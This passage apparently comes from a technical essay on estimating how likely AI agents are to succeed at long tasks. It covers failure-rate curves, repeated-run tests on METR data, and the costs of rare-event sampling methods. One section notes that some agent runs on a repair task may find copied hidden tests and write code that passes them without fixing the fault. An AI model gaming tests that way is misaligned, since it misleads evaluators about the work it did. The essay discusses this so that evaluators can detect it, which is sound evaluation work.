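where c sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k = 1, falls if k is smaller and rises if k is larger. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans.

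Estimates of rare success depend heavily on the choice of curve. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks. For a 17-hour task, the half-life rule gives a success probability of about one in 131,000. A Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives about 2%, roughly 3,000 times higher.

Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like these can't establish that the failure rate falls within a task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of ten minutes, and the rest are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The average success rate is then 47% at one hour and 44% at two hours, whereas a single constant failure rate would predict 0.47², or 22%, at two hours. The failure rate is constant within every task, but it seems to fall overall because nearly all the tasks that agents still complete at two hours are easy.

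Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. In this example, the chance that two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed is 44%, the same as the chance that a single run of a two-hour task succeeds. More generally, in Zhao's model the chance that two runs both succeed at length t equals the chance that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t, where k now describes the failure rate within a task.

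This test gave no evidence of a falling failure rate for any model in METR's repeated runs. For all five leading models in an older data release, it pointed to a rising rate. The newer release gave mixed results, and when Zhao used only tasks with measured human completion times, none of its ten leading models showed a clear rise. The test assumes, among other things, that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length. An apparent rise could also mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs.

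The METR data also show that success depends strongly on the task. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on the same task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

Experiments that vary the length of one kind of task provide more direct evidence. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three curves for 36 combinations of model and task. A geometric decline, which corresponds to a constant failure rate, fitted best in 28. In the other eight, success stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then dropped sharply. The decline was steepest in a cipher task, where one early mistake makes every later step wrong. These artificial tasks repeat similar operations, unlike the repair task, which requires a different kind of work at each stage.

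A constant failure rate therefore seems to describe some repetitive tasks fairly well, but nobody has shown that it holds for varied work. An evaluator who needs the probability for a particular task still has to measure it on that task.

### What the successful runs reveal

Reading the successful runs from any of these methods could show how the agent finishes the task. In the repair task, some runs might find the real cause of the fault, while others find a copy of the hidden tests and write code that passes them without fixing the fault. An evaluator may count only the first kind of run as a success, or may care most about the second kind.

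The number of runs on each route can be a misleading guide to the route's probability. Suppose a weighted ensemble produces 32 successful runs. Thirty used the copied tests and have a weight of 0.0000001 each, and two made a real repair and have a weight of 0.000004 each. The real repairs make up 6% of the successful runs but 73% of the success probability.

The runs would also show when the agent falls behind. If most successful runs find the cause before step 80, a run that is still searching at step 150 has little chance, and the evaluator can put it in a different bin from a run at the same milestone with more steps left. If many successes come in the last few steps before the limit, a slightly longer limit might raise the success rate considerably.

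### Cost and related copies

Suppose a full run of the repair task costs $5. Forward flux sampling with 1,000 trial runs at each of the five stages would cost about as much as 2,800 full runs, or $14,000, if milestones come at regular intervals and failed trials use all their remaining steps. Under the ideal assumptions used earlier, the relative error is 21%. Direct sampling would cost about $11 million to achieve the same error.

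The real error would be larger, because early and late arrivals have different chances of finishing in time and a good plan can help at every later stage. The stages also have to run one after another. Weighted ensemble can run all its walkers in parallel, although the fast ones must wait for the slow ones at each check.

A weighted ensemble with 200 walkers would cost about $1,000, and ten independent repeats would cost $10,000. But 200 walkers may well be too few. A calculation with 14,336 walkers was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling when the rare event was a toxic story, which is about as rare as success on the repair task. The same number of agent runs would cost about $72,000.

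Copies of an agent also start with the same record, including any plan written in it, so they may do nearly the same things. Becker and colleagues considered making new copies wait before they could split again, but found no significant benefit in their systems, probably because random motion soon separated the copies. Agents may take longer to diverge. An evaluator can test this by starting 20 runs from one saved state and comparing what they do before the next check. If most make the same edits, the checks should be further apart.

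Because of this shared ancestry, the error estimate again has to come from separate calculations. Berryman and Schilling recommend at least two, using the average from one to work out the variance in the other. On the repair task, each calculation would have to start from step 1, because two calculations that shared even the first saved states could both contain the same lucky plan.
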